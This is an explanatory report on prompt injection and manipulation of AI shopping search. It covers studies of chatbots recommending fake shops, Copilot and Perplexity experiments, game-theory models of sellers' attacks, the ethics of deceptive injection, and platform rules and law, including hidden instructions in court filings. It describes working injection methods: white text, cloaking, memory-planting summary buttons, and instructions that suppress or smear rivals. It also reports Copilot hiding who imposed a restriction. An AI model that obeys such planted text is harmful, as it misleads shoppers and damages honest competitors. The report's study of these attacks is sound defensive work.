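### Risky shops in chatbot answers

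In September 2026, Podqi, a company that sells brand protection, asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity five shopping questions about each of 151 brands, such as where to buy the brand and whether it had regional websites. It then examined the 4,437 websites mentioned in the 6,795 answers. About 9% of the answers included a website that Podqi considered risky. Landymore (2026), in *AI Chatbots Won't Stop Recommending Scam Websites to People Trying to Shop*, reports rates of 15% for Perplexity, 8% for ChatGPT and 4% for Gemini.

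Risky sites appeared in 9% of answers. Of those answers, 57% presented the site as a place to shop, 34% listed it without comment and 9% gave a warning. Roughly one in twenty of all answers therefore presented a risky site as a place to shop.

Of the 718 websites Podqi labelled "risky", however, 351 were suspected fakes and 367 were dead addresses, according to unwire.hk's *AI 購物搜尋推薦假網店 研究發現有問題網站比例近一成* (2026). Somebody could register a dead address and open a fake shop there, but until then a shopper who follows the link loses only a few seconds.

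Clubic's *Chatbots IA* reports that when Podqi asked about a brand's regional websites, 16% of answers included a risky site, even for some of the roughly 40 brands that have no local shops. Questions about where to buy a brand produced fewer risky sites (6%), but only one of those 82 answers carried a warning. Risky sites appeared about half as often for large brands as for small ones.

Podqi benefits from alarm about fake shops, and Infobae's *Los chatbots de IA recomendaron tiendas falsas en hasta 15% de las respuestas* (2026) notes that one of the brands Podqi tested is its client. Podqi also wrote the questions and included streetwear labels that counterfeiters often copy. The rates therefore don't measure how often ordinary shoppers see such sites.

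The test also doesn't show prompt injection. A cloned shop can get into an answer because it carries the brand's name and looks real, without giving the model any instructions. Of the risky sites that came up for the regional question, 36% had a country code or region name in their address, which is enough to look official. Podqi's results are evidence of how AI search treats the dishonest pages it finds, and injection is only one way such a page could get recommended.

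Cloned shops can cause serious harm. In June 2026 Ask Silver, a scam-checking service, found ChatGPT linking to counterfeit versions of two British retailers, Russell & Bromley and Dunelm. The fake shops took customers' payment details and delivered nothing. Shah's *ChatGPT shopping results hijacked by cloned retail websites* (2026) reports a suspicion by Anna Jones of Ask Silver that someone may have deliberately "poisoned" the system. OpenAI said it had removed the sites from its search index.

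### Harm to rivals

An honest competitor can lose recommendations even when the attacker never mentions it, as the second camera did in the 2024 tests on Copilot. An attacker can also target a rival directly. Nestaas and colleagues placed an instruction on one news page telling Copilot not to mention stories from an invented newspaper. In one reply, Copilot summarised the other outlets and said it could not cover that newspaper because of "certain restrictions", without saying who had imposed them. A version of the instruction that promoted the newspaper implied that every other outlet had been involved in human trafficking. Because only a language model reads such an accusation, a company can hardly respond to it as it would to a bad public review.

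Marketers worry more about planted complaints than about injections. Jordan Parkes, head of the research company ZeroClick Labs, told Digiday that competitors can't really push a brand down in ChatGPT but can "trash your reputation". Copilot's behaviour in 2024 contradicts the claim that competitors can't push a brand down. Digiday also cites a survey of 1,000 consumers by Skyword, a content marketing agency, in which only 29% said they would believe the advertiser if it disagreed with an AI answer. A company therefore can't count on using its own website to correct a false answer about itself.

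Charlie Terry, who runs the marketing agency CEEK, thinks a smear is hard to achieve because AI systems draw on many sources. That is plausible for Nikon but not for a small camera maker with four reviews. Small companies also have trouble proving a smear, because a coordinated one looks much like a run of honest bad reviews. A company that demands the removal of a supposed smear may be trying to get rid of honest reviews.

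Defences could give attackers a new way to harm competitors. Nestaas and colleagues mention an old SEO trick of using prohibited methods to boost a competitor's page in the hope that the search engine will punish the competitor. If AI search starts dropping pages that contain injections, a seller could post an injection in the comments on a rival's website to get the rival's page dropped.

### When many sellers attack at once

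Nestaas and colleagues also studied what happens when injections spread. They asked Copilot and Perplexity to choose among four competing products and varied how many of the product pages contained an injection. A seller without an injection could get more recommendations by adding one, no matter how many competitors already had. But once injections had spread, the systems recommended all the products less often than when no page contained one. Claude 3 Opus, which Perplexity offered as one of its models, often refused to recommend anything when several pages contained injections.

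The pattern held when the invented products competed with real cameras and books, though its severity varied between models. It also appeared when assistants chose news plugins. Claude normally picked a plugin that gathered news from several outlets, but a single outlet could override that choice with an attack. When several outlets attacked, Claude went back to the neutral plugin or used none.

Shoppers are harmed too. In the book experiments, when a system recommended just one book, that book's page nearly always contained an injection, so a shopper who wanted a single recommendation would usually have been sent to a seller who cheated. When an assistant refused to answer, the shopper would have received no recommendation.

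In C-SEO Bench, the average gain from honest rewriting also shrank as more sellers did it, but only towards zero, whereas injections can leave every seller worse off than before.

### A two-seller example

Economists call this situation a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose two camera makers earn the following profits per month, in thousands of dollars, depending on whether they use injections:

| | Rival holds back | Rival attacks |
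|---|---|---|
| **You hold back** | 50 | 20 |
| **You attack** | 60 | 35 |

If its rival holds back, a maker earns 60 by attacking and 50 by holding back. If the rival attacks, the maker earns 35 by attacking and 20 by holding back. Each maker earns more by attacking in both cases, so both attack and earn 35 each, although each would have earned 50 if both had held back.

That reasoning applies to a single month. Over many months, a maker who attacks today can expect the rival to attack later. Suppose each follows the rule of holding back until the other attacks and then attacking forever. Let w be the weight a maker gives to next month's profit compared with this month's, so that a dollar next month is worth w dollars now and a dollar in two months is worth w². Holding back forever is worth

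50 + 50w + 50w² + … = 50 / (1 − w)

Attacking now is worth 60 this month and 35 in every later month:

60 + 35w / (1 − w)

Holding back is at least as good when 50 ≥ 60(1 − w) + 35w, which simplifies to

w ≥ (60 − 50) / (60 − 35) = 0.4

The attacker gains 10 once and then loses 15 every month. If each month counts 0.3 times as much as the month before, the future losses add up to about 6.4, so attacking is profitable. At a weight of 0.4 the losses equal the gain of 10, and at 0.9 they add up to 135.

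The weight w measures how much a company values next month's profit relative to this month's, and it includes the chance that the company will still be in business. An established company's w is probably well over 0.4, while a fake shop that plans to disappear after Christmas gives next month almost no weight. A weight above 0.4 makes restraint possible but doesn't guarantee it, because two makers who each expect the other to attack will both do so however patient they are.

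### Why a partial defence can encourage attacks

Hu (2025) analyses a more detailed version in *Dynamics of Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Model-Based Search Engines*. Two sellers of interchangeable products share a market. An attack costs c, measured as a share of one round's market, and succeeds with probability p. If only one attack succeeds, that seller takes the whole market. If both succeed, the sellers split a market that has shrunk to a fraction β of its size because the answers have become worse. With the same rule of permanent retaliation, sellers hold back if they weigh the next round by at least

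(p − 2c) / (p + (1 − β)p²)

Suppose attacks are free and β is 0.4. If attacks succeed half the time, the threshold for holding back is 0.77. If a defence cuts their success rate to 10%, the threshold rises to 0.94. Two sellers who value the next round at 0.9 times the current one would hold back before the defence and attack after it.

This happens because the defence reduces the lasting loss that deters sellers from attacking more than it reduces the immediate gain from attacking first. The first attacker's immediate gain falls from 25% of the market to 5%. The lasting loss comes only from rounds in which both sellers' attacks succeed, and those become 25 times rarer, so each seller's expected loss per round falls from 7.5% of the market to 0.3%.

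Hu also describes a "futile defense region", where sellers can choose how strong an attack to build and a limit on success rates has no effect because they would choose a lower rate anyway. With the numbers above, they would choose about 9%, so limiting success to 50% or even 10% would not reduce the temptation.

More attacks need not mean more damage, though. In the example, if both sellers attack at a 10% success rate, the market loses only 0.6% of its value per round, so the defence can still be worth having. Some of Hu's assumptions are also doubtful. Sellers in the model can see whether their rival attacked, while a real seller may see only that its recommendations have fallen. Hu accepts this and notes that poorer information would make restraint harder to sustain. The model also gives both sellers' attacks the same success rate, so a seller who chooses a weak attack assumes that the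 rival will retaliate with an equally weak one, and it isn't clear why the rival would.

The most useful result is that, in the same example with attacks succeeding 10% of the time, a cost of about a quarter of 1% of one round's market would make the sellers hold back again. Operators can impose costs even when they can't stop every attack, for instance by temporarily removing an offending website from the results. Hu recommends penalising attempts whether or not they succeed, and concentrating on the seller most tempted to attack, because that seller determines whether restraint lasts.

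The real cost of an attack is hard to estimate. Hu compared the computing bills from Pfrommer and colleagues' experiments, which ranged from $15 to $450, with assumed profits of $1,000 to $100,000 per round. The cost came to between 0.015% and 45% of the profit at stake.

### The argument that injection deceives the shopper

A practice can harm people without being wrong, as ordinary competition does. The moral case against injection is that it deceives:

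1. A shopper who asks AI search for the best camera takes the answer as a judgement on the evidence.
2. An injected instruction changes the answer by another route, without adding evidence.
3. The shopper doesn't know about the instruction and would object to it.
4. So the seller has deliberately given the shopper a false belief about why the answer favours that camera.

The false belief is about why the camera was recommended, so the argument works even if everything the answer says about the camera is true. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) objects to adverts inside seemingly neutral answers on similar grounds, because error-free text can still have a hidden commercial purpose and weaken people's ability to choose for themselves.

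The first premise is mostly right. Digiday reports that web users tend to see AI results as neutral. Some shoppers are more cynical, and people consulted a second source in 38% of sessions, which suggests that they don't take every answer as final. But the premise doesn't require blind trust, because a shopper can think that a chatbot makes mistakes and still assume that its answer came from comparing the cameras.

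All marketing steers people, so an argument that injection is wrong has to explain why it is worse than a slogan. Buyers can see that an advert comes from the seller and discount it. An injected instruction also serves the seller, but the shopper sees only the assistant's answer. One way to test a technique is to imagine the assistant disclosing it in the answer. A shopper could still accept "This camera has the best reviews" as a reason to buy, but not "I put this camera first because its page contained an instruction to do so."

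Some methods that contain no instruction also do badly on this test. Nestaas and colleagues found that an injection worked better when it echoed the shopper's request. When the shopper asked for the best camera and the page called its camera the best to buy, the answer included only that camera 36% of the time, compared with 0% to 9% otherwise. Echoing a shopper's words adds no evidence about a camera. But conventional SEO encourages sellers to match the words people search for, and Nestaas and colleagues doubt that anyone can draw a clear line between this and manipulation. I think the difference is one of degree, because a page that uses its customers' vocabulary still describes the product in a way they can read and dispute, whereas a command to the model describes nothing.

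AI assistants already have commercial biases. Chen and Koudas gave identical products different names and found that brand reputation sways assistants. Researchers can also make models favour paying sellers. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) reports this effect in twelve models. A short request from the user removed it, although harmful sponsored products remained a concern. *Monetizing Intelligence* (2026) warns that a sponsored comparison may favour a product that suits the user less well.

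Official adverts in today's assistants work differently from prompt injection. According to *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (2026), platforms generally label them and keep them apart from the answer. ChatGPT's adverts may appear below the response, and no publicly documented system auctions places inside the answer's text. Even if an operator secretly sold such places, that would be another deception and would not excuse prompt injection.

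An unknown camera maker has a better argument for using injection, because if the model unfairly prefers famous brands, an injection might only correct that bias. But injection helps the unknown makers that are willing to cheat, and honest newcomers then have to compete with them as well as with the famous brands.

**Publishers losing traffic can fairly defend themselves.** Their grievance is real: the Ipsos study, which a publishers' trade body launched, found that referral traffic had fallen by 7.1% on average, and Pew's figures are consistent with that. A publisher can reasonably use text on its own pages to tell AI systems not to copy them, since that mainly affects the company doing the copying. It is also fair to ask for credit when an answer uses the article. Telling AI systems to treat the site as the only trustworthy source is harder to justify, because it misleads readers, who have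 done the publisher no wrong.

An injected instruction makes a difference only when the model would otherwise have chosen another product. Sometimes the seller's product is the best choice and the model would have missed it, so the instruction corrects the model by luck. But even a seller who sincerely believes in their product is badly placed to know when that happens, because any seller can tell themselves that their product is the best, and the same instruction is used for a parent who wants a simple camera and a diver who needs a waterproof one.

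The third premise has the least direct evidence, since no survey in this literature has measured how shoppers feel about injected recommendations. In the experiment in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), participants chose a book without knowing that a fifth of the books were sponsored. The researchers then told them and let them choose again. A similar test with injected instructions would show how many shoppers change their minds once they know about the injection.

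Sellers' own behaviour is some evidence that users would object. Several of the injections in the 2024 experiments told the assistant to keep the message secret, and real promotional prompts often sit inside a button that mentions only a summary. Microsoft compares these buttons to adware, software that displays unwanted adverts, because both arrive without the user's informed consent. It also describes a hypothetical case that a parent would surely object to. The parent asks whether an online game is safe for an eight-year-old, and the assistant leaves out the unmoderated chat because it has stored a note that the game's publisher is an authority.

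A seller whose instruction fails has still tried to deceive shoppers, even though none were harmed. Most plain instructions now fail, but the seller is to blame for the attempt whichever model reads the page.

### Visible notes to AI systems

Some sellers put their instructions in visible text, such as a website's footer, where competitors, journalists and search operators can read them. This removes the objection that the instructions are secret, but it does little to inform shoppers, who read the AI's answer and hardly ever open the page.

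Whether this argument applies to a visible note depends on what the note asks for. "Please mention our five-year warranty" adds at most a fact to the answer, which the shopper can weigh like any other. "Rank this camera first" contains no fact for the shopper to weigh, so it is as deceptive in visible text as in hidden white text.

Harder cases lie between the two. A note asking assistants to mention a product's warranty but not its recent recall distorts the comparison, even if the warranty is real. Even a harmless request may displace a mention of a rival's better warranty, though so may any well-written product page.

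### Testing on the live web

Researchers who study whether manipulation works on real products face a milder version of the same problem, because a test on the live web can mislead people who never agreed to take part. Participants in the book experiment learned the truth afterwards, but researchers cannot find and debrief strangers who read a false AI answer.

Nestaas and colleagues limited the risk by using low-ranking pages about invented products. They accused no real company on a public page, and they privately ran the plugin tests that involved real news organisations. Their one test with an ordinary search targeted only their own laboratory. Zhang and colleagues went further and posted nothing publicly, so they could not tell whether a real forum post would have survived.

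Experiments with invented brands can still put real companies at risk. Ahrefs, which sells SEO tools, made up a brand called Xarumei for *I Ran an AI Misinformation Experiment. Every Marketer Should See the Results* and asked chatbots about it, including questions about a defective product and a Black Friday sales spike that never existed. Perplexity failed about 40% of the questions, confusing the brand with Xiaomi, a real company, and insisting that it made smartphones. If the false stories had been worse, they could have harmed Xiaomi. Researchers can reduce this risk by checking how AI systems interpret an invented name before publishing anything about it.

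Researchers who publish false pages should delete them afterwards and, because AI search can go on citing deleted pages, keep repeating their questions until the claims disappear. Liu and colleagues' purchase from a GEO vendor is also open to objection, because it gave the vendor business and put false posts on websites whose owners had not agreed to the test. But it produced evidence about the trade that a simulation could not, and the $14 they paid is unlikely to have encouraged anyone much.

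Publishing the results also creates a risk, because the paper includes the wording of injections that had worked. Nestaas and colleagues warned the affected companies and then waited 90 days before releasing the paper, as security researchers normally do with software flaws. The delay helps less with prompt injection than with an ordinary bug, because no company could fully fix prompt injection in 90 days.

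## What platform rules and the law say

Google prohibits website owners from manipulating its AI answers and can remove offending sites from its results. The law is less specific. Rules against false advertising and fake reviews already cover much planted content, but it is unclear whether they cover text that only instructs a model and makes no claim about the product. No regulator or court appears to have acted against a company for injecting instructions into AI search, although Microsoft found 31 companies trying something similar through links.

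### Google's spam policy

Google defines spam as techniques for deceiving users or manipulating its search systems into featuring content prominently. On 15 May 2026 it added "attempting to manipulate generative AI responses in Google Search" to the definition as an example. In a statement quoted in Search Engine Roundtable's *Google* (2026), the company said it wanted to make clear that its policies apply to all of Google Search. The marketing news site PPC Land (2026) notes that Google added no new rules. The existing ones now explicitly cover AI Overviews and AI Mode.

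Because the definition covers attempts, a seller can break the policy even with an instruction that fails, as most plain instructions now do.

Hidden instructions broke Google's rules even before May. An older rule bans content that visitors can't easily see and that a site owner added solely to manipulate search engines. Google gives white text on a white background, off-screen text and zero-size fonts as examples. It allows tabs that open when a visitor clicks, and text meant for screen readers. The May wording more clearly covers visible instructions, such as one in a page's footer.

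Google uses software and sometimes human reviewers to find violations. The reviewers can impose a penalty called a manual action. An offending site may rank lower or disappear from the results. If the owner keeps trying to evade the policy, such as by moving the content to a new site, Google may remove more of the site's pages. Anyone can report a site, so an honest camera maker has a much cheaper remedy than a lawsuit.

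Several of Google's categories of spam fit methods that sellers use on AI search, but most of Google's examples concern ordinary rankings, so some of these matches are uncertain:

| What the camera seller does | Closest part of Google's policy | How well it fits |
|---|---|---|
| Hides an instruction in white text | Hidden text | Clearly |
| Shows an instruction only to Google's crawler | Cloaking | Clearly |
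| Publishes hundreds of near-identical "best camera" pages | Scaled content abuse | Clearly |
| Puts an instruction in a visible footer | The May 2026 wording | Fairly clearly |
| Posts disguised adverts in forum threads | User-generated spam | Fairly clearly |
| Pays a well-known website to host an article | Site reputation policy | Only if the site's ranking is the main reason |
| Adds a "Summarize with AI" link that plants a memory | Malicious practices, which defy users' expectations | Doubtfully |
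| Publishes one list with its own camera first | None by name | Unclear |
| Rewrites an honest page in the style models prefer | None by name | Unclear |

Optimisation is hardest to distinguish from manipulation in the last two rows. Many of Google's rules depend on whether a site owner acted "primarily" or "solely" to influence rankings, but a seller who rewrites a product page usually wants both to inform buyers and to rank higher. Trying to rank higher isn't spam in itself, because Google advises website owners to do ordinary SEO. Google also reserves the right to act against types of spam it hasn't listed.

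Self-promoting lists are the most pressing unclear case. Marketers reported in May 2025 that a company could get AI Overviews to call it the best in its field by publishing an article that said so, even on its own website. Lily Ray of the marketing agency Amsive called the tactic "remarkably simple".

It is also unclear whether a company risks a Google penalty by paying for praise that doesn't include a link. Google treats it as link spam when a seller pays for an article, or sends a free product in exchange for one, and the article includes a link that counts towards rankings. But AI search can recommend a brand from a mention without a link. PPC Land lists "inauthentic mentions" among the practices that Google bans, but the policy has no such category, and the wording PPC Land quotes is only advice that seeking them "isn't as helpful as it might seem".

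There seems to be no public record of Google penalising a site for an injected instruction. Such a penalty could easily go unnoticed, because Google doesn't always explain its actions. In March 2026, for example, it completed a worldwide spam update without disclosing what kind of spam it was targeting. Google can also take years to develop ways of enforcing a rule. PPC Land notes that its software for detecting unnatural links developed over a decade, from the Penguin update in 2012 to the full use of a newer system in December 2022.

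Google's penalties also depend on where the searcher is. In November 2025 the European Commission opened an investigation into Google's site reputation policy, using the Digital Markets Act, the EU's competition law for the largest technology platforms. Google no longer applies manual actions under that policy to results shown in the European Economic Area. It may instead rank the hosted pages separately from the rest of the site. A paid article on a famous newspaper's website could therefore lead to a penalty in American results but only lose the ranking benefit of the newspaper's reputation in European ones.

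### Bing, OpenAI and Perplexity

Unlike Google's, Microsoft's guidelines for website owners mention prompt injection by name. Microsoft tells owners not to add content that attempts it on the language models Bing uses, and warns that Bing may demote or delist sites that do. Microsoft and Google agreed in February 2026 that making separate pages for AI crawlers counts as cloaking, according to PPC Land.

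OpenAI and Perplexity don't appear to have published a comparable spam policy for websites. OpenAI's usage policies bind users of its services, so a camera seller who only publishes a web page hasn't agreed to them. Both companies can still choose which pages their systems retrieve, as OpenAI did when it removed the cloned British shops.

### Deception and fake reviews in the United States

Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) Act prohibits unfair or deceptive business practices. Under the FTC's long-standing test, a practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably about something that matters to their choice. The FTC doesn't have to prove that the company meant to deceive.

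An invented test result on a product page fails this test whether a shopper reads it directly or through an AI answer. An instruction to rank a camera first is harder to classify because it contains no false claim. The FTC could argue that the practice misleads shoppers about why the camera was recommended, which is also the main moral objection to injection. It already treats undisclosed paid endorsements as deceptive because buyers judge praise differently when they know who paid for it. A seller could reply that shoppers never saw the instruction and that the AI company wrote the answer. No court has decided between these arguments.

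The FTC's rule on fake reviews, in force since October 2024, is more precise. It prohibits companies from creating, buying or selling reviews and testimonials by people who don't exist or never used the product. Courts can impose penalties of more than $50,000 per violation. The rule also prohibits a company from presenting a review site it controls as independent. A camera maker may put its own camera first in a list on its own website, but it breaks the rule if it publishes the list on a site it controls that poses as an independent photography magazine.

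It is less clear whether the rule covers a fake review hidden in a page's code. The rule defines a testimonial partly by what consumers are likely to believe about it, and consumers don't read the hidden text. Hidden text that only tells the AI what to do is not a review.

The FTC has recently become more reluctant to pursue companies that supply the tools. It had accused Rytr, which sells an AI writing service, of giving customers the means to generate fake reviews, and Rytr had agreed to an order to stop offering a review-writing service. The FTC later set that order aside, according to the consumer-protection lawyer Anthony DiResta. It said the complaint hadn't alleged that Rytr wrote deceptive marketing itself, that its product was inherently deceptive, or that Rytr had reason to know customers would break the law.

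That reasoning would protect a general writing tool better than a plugin that adds "remember this company" to every summary link by default. The plugin's maker wrote the hidden request, which misleads the readers who click the button.

### The FTC's proposed statement on AI accuracy

In July 2026 the FTC proposed its *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), which concerns companies that market AI systems and is not a rule on prompt injection. The FTC argues that these companies have led consumers to expect accurate and objective answers, so a company that secretly designs its system to pursue another goal may be deceiving them. Inside Privacy's *FTC Seeks Comment on Proposed Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy* (2026) notes that this goal need not be ideological, and that a company can reduce its risk through prominent disclosure.

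The proposal might therefore cover an AI company that secretly favoured camera makers who paid it. It would not cover a camera maker that injects text into someone else's system, because the camera maker isn't marketing the AI. It probably wouldn't cover the deceived AI company either, since the FTC distinguishes deliberate steering from errors caused by the limits of the technology. That company could still get into legal trouble for overstating how reliable its answers are.

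The proposal could indirectly help a case against an injector. If the FTC establishes that shoppers reasonably expect AI answers to be objective, it becomes easier to argue that secretly biasing those answers misleads them. The FTC stopped taking comments on 31 July and hasn't said when it will adopt a final version, according to PYMNTS.

### Lawsuits between competitors

An American company can sue a competitor under a federal law called the Lanham Act if the competitor's advertising makes a false or misleading statement of fact that matters to buyers and harms the company. Shoppers can't sue under it. Courts treat vague boasts such as "the best camera in the world" as puffery, which buyers aren't expected to take as fact.

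A planted claim that a competitor's cameras catch fire fits the Lanham Act well, but an instruction to leave the competitor out does not. If only AI systems can read the claim, the competitor would also have to persuade a court that the claim counts as advertising to the public. Proving harm would be even harder, because the competitor would need to show that the text caused the AI to recommend its cameras less often, and assistants' recommendations vary even without interference.

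Bush and Gray (2026), in *AI Prompt-Injection Hacking Creates Emerging Legal Risks*, suggest that competitors who use injection may face claims for fraud, unfair competition or unauthorised computer access, but they cite no case over biased recommendations. In the commercial lawsuit they describe, the medical AI company OpenEvidence accused its rival Doximity in June 2025 of using prompt injection to steal its trade secrets.

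### Computer-misuse law

The main American anti-hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, mostly punishes people who access a computer without authorisation. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court compared authorisation to a gate that is either up or down. Khanna argues in *Ignore Prior Instructions*, a student essay in the Cornell Policy Review, that an indirect injection passes through no closed gate, because the seller puts text on its own page and the AI system has permission to read it. The legal scholar Orin Kerr considers SQL injection illegal, but it differs from indirect injection because the attacker sends a command to another person's server.

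In *When Manipulating AI Is a Crime* (2024), the legal scholar Ido Kilovaty argues that some forms of prompt injection may violate federal law. The argument concerns users who type prompts to get past an AI system's restrictions, so it doesn't settle whether the law also covers a seller that puts such prompts on its own website.

A federal appeals court has since made a broad reading harder to defend. Amazon had sued Perplexity over a browser assistant that shopped in customers' Amazon accounts at their request, and a lower court had ordered Perplexity to stop. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) reports that the Ninth Circuit lifted that order on 4 August 2026. The judges took "access" to mean "entering a computer system itself", and held that the customer, not Perplexity, had done this because the assistant worked through the customer's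 own computer.

The Amazon case did not involve prompt injection, and the judges assessed only which side was likely to win. They also said a more autonomous agent might change the result. But a seller who only publishes a page that an AI system later reads seems even further from entering a computer than Perplexity was.

Another part of the Act punishes anyone who knowingly transmits a "program, information, code, or command" and so intentionally damages a computer, even without accessing it. Khanna questions whether ordinary language qualifies, but the word "information" seems broad enough to include a sentence. Khanna's stronger reason for doubt is that the seller's text has an effect only if the AI system follows it.

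The Act's definition of "damage" includes impairing the integrity of data. A biased comparison of cameras hardly fits that definition. A false preference saved in an AI assistant's memory comes closer, because it changes stored data. A prosecutor would still have to prove that the marketer intended damage, and the case would be complicated by the fact that the user's own click delivers the text.

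Khanna wants Congress to extend the Act to cover people who make an authorised AI system act against its user's aims. Khanna also proposes requiring companies that deploy AI agents to take reasonable precautions, and cites as a precedent the clothing company Guess, which in 2003 settled FTC charges that it had failed to protect customers against SQL injection. The comparison is weak, because SQL injection has a reliable fix and prompt injection doesn't.

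### The European Union

The EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive bans practices that fall short of professional diligence and are likely to distort consumers' buying decisions. It also bans hiding a commercial purpose, posing as a consumer and publishing fake reviews. A disguised forum post clearly breaks these rules. An injected instruction may also break the general ban, which doesn't require a false statement. The main uncertainty is whether text written for a model counts as a practice aimed at consumers, and no court appears to have decided this.

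The directive also requires search providers to disclose paid rankings. Because that duty applies to the provider, it doesn't cover a seller who uses prompt injection to rank higher without paying anyone.

The Digital Services Act likewise regulates online services, not ordinary sellers. The largest search engines, including Google Search and Bing, must assess and reduce the systemic risks of their services, taking deliberate manipulation into account. Widespread injection in answers about medicines might count as a systemic risk, though one biased answer about cameras wouldn't. If it did, the Commission could fine an operator that ignored it up to 6% of its worldwide turnover.

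### The Munich ruling on AI Overviews

On 28 May 2026, a regional court in Munich held Google directly liable for false statements in its AI Overviews. The answers had linked two publishing companies to scams and dubious subscription schemes, apparently because the AI confused them with other businesses. According to The Decoder's *Landmark German ruling declares Google's AI Overviews are Google's own words* (2026), the court treated the answers as Google's own content and rejected the argument that users should check them.

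PPC Land's *Google loses host privilege for AI Overviews on three grounds in Munich* (2026) explains that German courts had for two decades treated search engines as indirect participants, liable only after someone told them about an obvious violation. The Munich court instead ordered Google not to repeat the claims, with fines of up to €250,000 per violation.

The ruling could help a company smeared by injection or planted content, because the company could act against Google without first finding out who wrote the text. It would help a camera maker less if an AI answer only ranked it too low, since the Munich case concerned false statements of fact. The court also didn't have to consider an answer that an outsider had deliberately corrupted.

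The decision is an interim injunction and may not last. Google maintains that its AI Overviews reflect information already on the web, and *Google pushes back against major Munich court ruling* (So, 2026) reported in June that the company was set to appeal.

### China

China's Anti-Unfair Competition Law bans false or misleading promotion and organising fake reviews to help another business promote itself. Under the second ban, GEO vendors could be liable for false posts they place for clients. The posts that Liu and colleagues bought on Chinese websites look like the kind of promotion the law targets. As in the United States, the law applies much more clearly to false claims than to instructions to an AI that make no factual claim.

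### Hidden instructions in court filings

Judges have punished people for hiding instructions to AI systems in lawsuits, but not in marketing. In July 2026 Matthew Elliott, representing himself against the New York Bariatric Group in Connecticut, filed a motion with tiny white text telling any AI system to agree with it. Judge Walter Spader noticed odd white space on a printed copy and ordered Elliott to explain himself. Elliott hid more text in later filings, including one on the morning of the hearing. He said he had been auditing the court's use of AI and that the later messages were a joke. *Court Sanction for Plaintiff's Use of Prompt-Injection* (Berman, 2026) quotes the sanctions decision at length.

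On 6 August Spader withdrew Elliott's right to file documents electronically, so Elliott must now file on paper and in person. Connecticut's courts don't use AI to review filings, and the hidden text had changed nothing, but Spader wrote that "the wrong lies in the attempt". He compared the text to a private message to the judge that the other side can't see or answer. Bush and Gray believe this is the first American decision to penalize a prompt injection aimed at a court.

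Two lawyers in Brazil hid an instruction telling a court's AI system to go easy on their filing and not to challenge the attached documents. Mondaq's *The Court Prompt Injection Was The Harmless One* (2026) reports that the system, Galileu, flagged the text before its model processed it. In May 2026 the court fined the lawyers 10% of the amount in dispute, about $16,000, and referred them for professional discipline.

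These decisions don't extend directly to camera sellers. Connecticut's new rule on AI concerns unreliable output, such as invented citations, so Spader relied on the duty of honesty towards the court and on his power to protect its proceedings. A seller owes Google or Perplexity no such duty. Spader's reasoning about concealment could apply to sellers more easily. Elliott could have addressed the AI in visible text, and Spader treated Elliott's choice to hide it as evidence of a malicious purpose. A regulator that found white text on a shop's website could draw the same conclusion.
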